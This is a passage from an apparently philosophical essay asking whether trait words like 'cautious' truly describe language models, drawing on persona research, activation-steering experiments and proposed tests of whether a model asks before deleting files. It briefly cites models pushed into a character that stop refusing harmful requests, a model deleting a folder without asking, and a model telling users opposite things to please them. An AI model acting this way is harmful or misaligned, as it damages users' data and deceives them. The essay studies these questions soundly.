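The philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of a real pattern gives a more general test. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (Keeling and Street, 2026) explains that a pattern is real if some description of the data is more efficient than listing every detail. Its example is the Game of Life, a grid of squares that switch on and off by simple rules. A "glider" is a shape that travels across the grid, and someone who knows about gliders can predict much of what the grid will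 do without computing every square.

The same test works for traits. A list of 1,000 deletions, each marked "asked" or "did not ask", takes 1,000 bits. If the model asked 95 per cent of the time, an efficient code needs only about

$$1000\,[-0.95\log_2 0.95 - 0.05\log_2 0.05] \approx 286$$

bits, plus a few more to state the rate. If it asked at random half the time, no code would save anything on average. A saving shows that there is a pattern, though not that "caution" is the right name for it, since a habit of always picking the first option compresses just as well. To deserve a broad trait word, the model's record with files, emails and contracts should compress nearly as well under one rule as under three separate ones.

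### Whether models have steady aims

Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, ask whether models have beliefs and desires. They find strong evidence that models represent the world but leave open whether models have sufficiently steady dispositions to act. Coding agents divide a job into parts, run tests and revise plans that fail, which looks like pursuing a goal. But users set those goals, each session starts afresh, and an agent's training, system prompt and user may all conflict.

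They think the most serious threat to the idea that models have minds may be that small changes to a prompt can change the outputs so much. They suggest two possible replies. Each session might be a separate agent with its own aims, or a single steady aim, such as pleasing the user, might explain the different outputs.

A steady aim to please the user would explain why a model tells two people opposite things, but not why the moral rankings changed when experimenters swapped two answer options, since the swap doesn't change what would please anyone.

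If each session is a separate agent, a trait that appears on both Monday and Friday is a similarity between different agents. "This model is cautious" would then be a claim about a kind, like "dachshunds are stubborn". Such a claim can still be useful, as it is to someone choosing a dog.

Shevlin compares three views of models' minds. The first is that models are mindless machines, so talk of their mental states is both false and inappropriate. The second is that they are mere roleplayers, whose "beliefs" a user can treat like those of a character in a novel. The third is that they are minimal cognitive agents, with something like beliefs and desires but perhaps little else. He thinks roleplay explains some odd self-descriptions well. For example, a Claude model running a vending machine business said it would deliver goods in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. But characters in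 a play behave coherently because actors with real aims perform them, so anyone who holds that models are mere roleplayers has to explain what takes the actor's place.

Shevlin also distinguishes deep concepts, such as nausea, which require a particular mechanism, from shallow ones, such as belief, which depend more on behaviour. "Anxious" is probably deep and "cautious" fairly shallow. Evidence that models feel no fear would then count against calling them anxious but hardly against calling them cautious. He thinks labels such as "deceitful" are appropriate if they track stable patterns of behaviour that hold across contexts. That standard is demanding for broad trait words, because their breadth has the least experimental support.

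### Changing the bearer

Another way to save a trait is to attribute it to a character. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, propose that pretraining teaches a network to simulate many characters and that post-training brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this view, users interact with something like a character in a story the network is writing. They are unsure how completely the persona selection model explains assistants' behavior.

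Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, give the idea a firmer basis. They define a persona as a stable profile of dispositions that can be identified again, and they look for its mechanism in the activations. They draw on Lu and colleagues, who had three open models answer questions in 275 roles and compared the resulting activations. In one model, Gemma 2 27B, only four dimensions accounted for 70 per cent of the variation between roles. The most important dimension in all three models ran from roles such as teacher and librarian to roles such as ghost and demon.

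Beckmann and Butlin also ran a small experiment on Qwen3 32B, using a conversation in which the model had gradually come to describe itself as conscious. They adjusted the activations stored from its earlier replies, moving them towards the assistant, but left the text unchanged. They then asked both versions "who are you?" ten times. The unedited model always called itself a ghost in the machine, and the edited one always called itself a language model. This suggests that a persona persists partly through stored activations and not only through the text of the conversation.

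They distinguish a persona from a role that the assistant is merely playing. In one study they cite, an assistant playing Voldemort still refused harmful requests, whereas a model pushed more deeply into the character did not. For the office manager, this means that a model told to talk like a pirate may still ask before it deletes anything, so a change of manner is weak evidence of a change of persona.

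Beckmann and Butlin consider one view on which the same persona recurs in many conversations, so "This model's assistant is cautious" can be a claim about a single, lasting bearer of that trait. On another view, each persona exists only within a conversation, so the claim is again about a kind. Beckmann and Butlin say that persona views would lose support if researchers found that mind-like states inside models do not depend on the active persona.

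Keeling and Street place the character in the conversation, where the user and the model sustain it together. They contrast it with Wilson, the volleyball that a castaway befriends in the film *Cast Away*. The castaway supplies everything Wilson seems to think, whereas a user does not supply everything a chatbot's character says. They are replying to the philosopher Jonathan Birch, who argues that a lasting companion is an illusion because different computers, sometimes in different cities, process successive steps of one conversation. They argue that if the character belongs to the conversation, it can survive a change of computer or even of model.

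Beckmann and Butlin think that a change of model brings a new mind, because the new model has to build its own activations from the transcript. For example, one model might be planning to end a rhyming line with "rabbit" when its replacement ends it with "habit". Their view and Keeling and Street's suggest different results for a test of caution in which researchers swap models halfway through a series of file jobs. The test could show whether the rate of asking before acting stays with the conversation or changes with the model. Keeling and Street's view has a further difficulty with an agent that works overnight, since no user is there to help sustain the character.

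Defenders of both views can also explain away too many failures. If a model deletes a folder without asking, a defender can always say that another character had replaced the careful one. This explains the deletion only if she can tell which character was present from evidence other than the deletion itself, such as activations recorded just before it.

### When refinement becomes empty rescue

A revision that saves a trait from a failed test should still rule out some possible behavior. Suppose there are ten kinds of job, and in each the model either mostly asks before acting or mostly does not. That makes $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ possible patterns. The claim that the model is cautious in all ten allows only one pattern, and permitting up to two exceptions raises that to $1 + 10 + 45 = 56$. If the defender names the exceptions in advance, the claim again allows only one.

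The claim "It has some stable pattern of its own" is consistent with all 1,024 patterns. It rules out a pattern that changes from week to week, but it doesn't help the manager predict what the model will do in any job she hasn't yet watched. The claim "It is always cautious by its own lights" rules out nothing. If the model deletes a folder, for example, a defender can say that the model must have judged the folder safe to delete.

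After each failure, a defender of the folk theory may discover that the instrument was faulty or that the model was playing another character. She refines the theory only when she uses that discovery to predict the next result.

### "Cautious" through successive revisions

The manager's colleague told her that her model is cautious, by which he meant that it is careful under any instructions and in any job. That claim is false if a persona prompt makes the same weights reckless, but she can revise it in several ways.

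| Revised claim | What it predicts | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Observed behaviour, not a questionnaire, shows how cautious a model is | Models that ask first more often in one batch of jobs also do so in the next | The models' order in one batch is unrelated to their order in the next |
| The default assistant is cautious | It asks about as often in every session, and lapses are concentrated where its activations have left the assistant's usual range | It lapses just as often while its activations are within that range |
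| It is cautious with files | It asks before deleting, moving or overwriting files of kinds it has not handled before | It asks only before deletions, or only in familiar folders |
| It checks before steps that it cannot undo | It asks before deleting a file that has no backup and before emailing clients, but seldom when a backup exists | A backup makes no difference, or it emails clients without asking |
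| It is cautious in its own way | Nothing | Nothing |

Not all the revisions narrow the trait. "Cautious with files" covers less than the original claim, but "checks before steps that it cannot undo" covers both deletions and emails again, and it predicts that the model will delete backed-up files without checking. The earlier claims gave no reason to look for that result, so finding it would be better evidence than another failure explained after the fact.

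She could test the rule with 100 copied folders, truthfully telling the model that 50 of them have a backup. If it asks before deleting 46 of the 50 folders without a backup and 12 of the 50 with one, the rule has passed a test it could easily have failed, and she should test it on emails next. If the model asks in 46 and 44 cases, the rule is wrong, although "asks before deleting" still fits most cases. If it asks for about half the folders of each kind, and repeated runs on the same folder disagree, no narrower rule about folders will predict when it asks. She should then stop calling the model cautious and keep the only copy of the accounts where it can't delete them.
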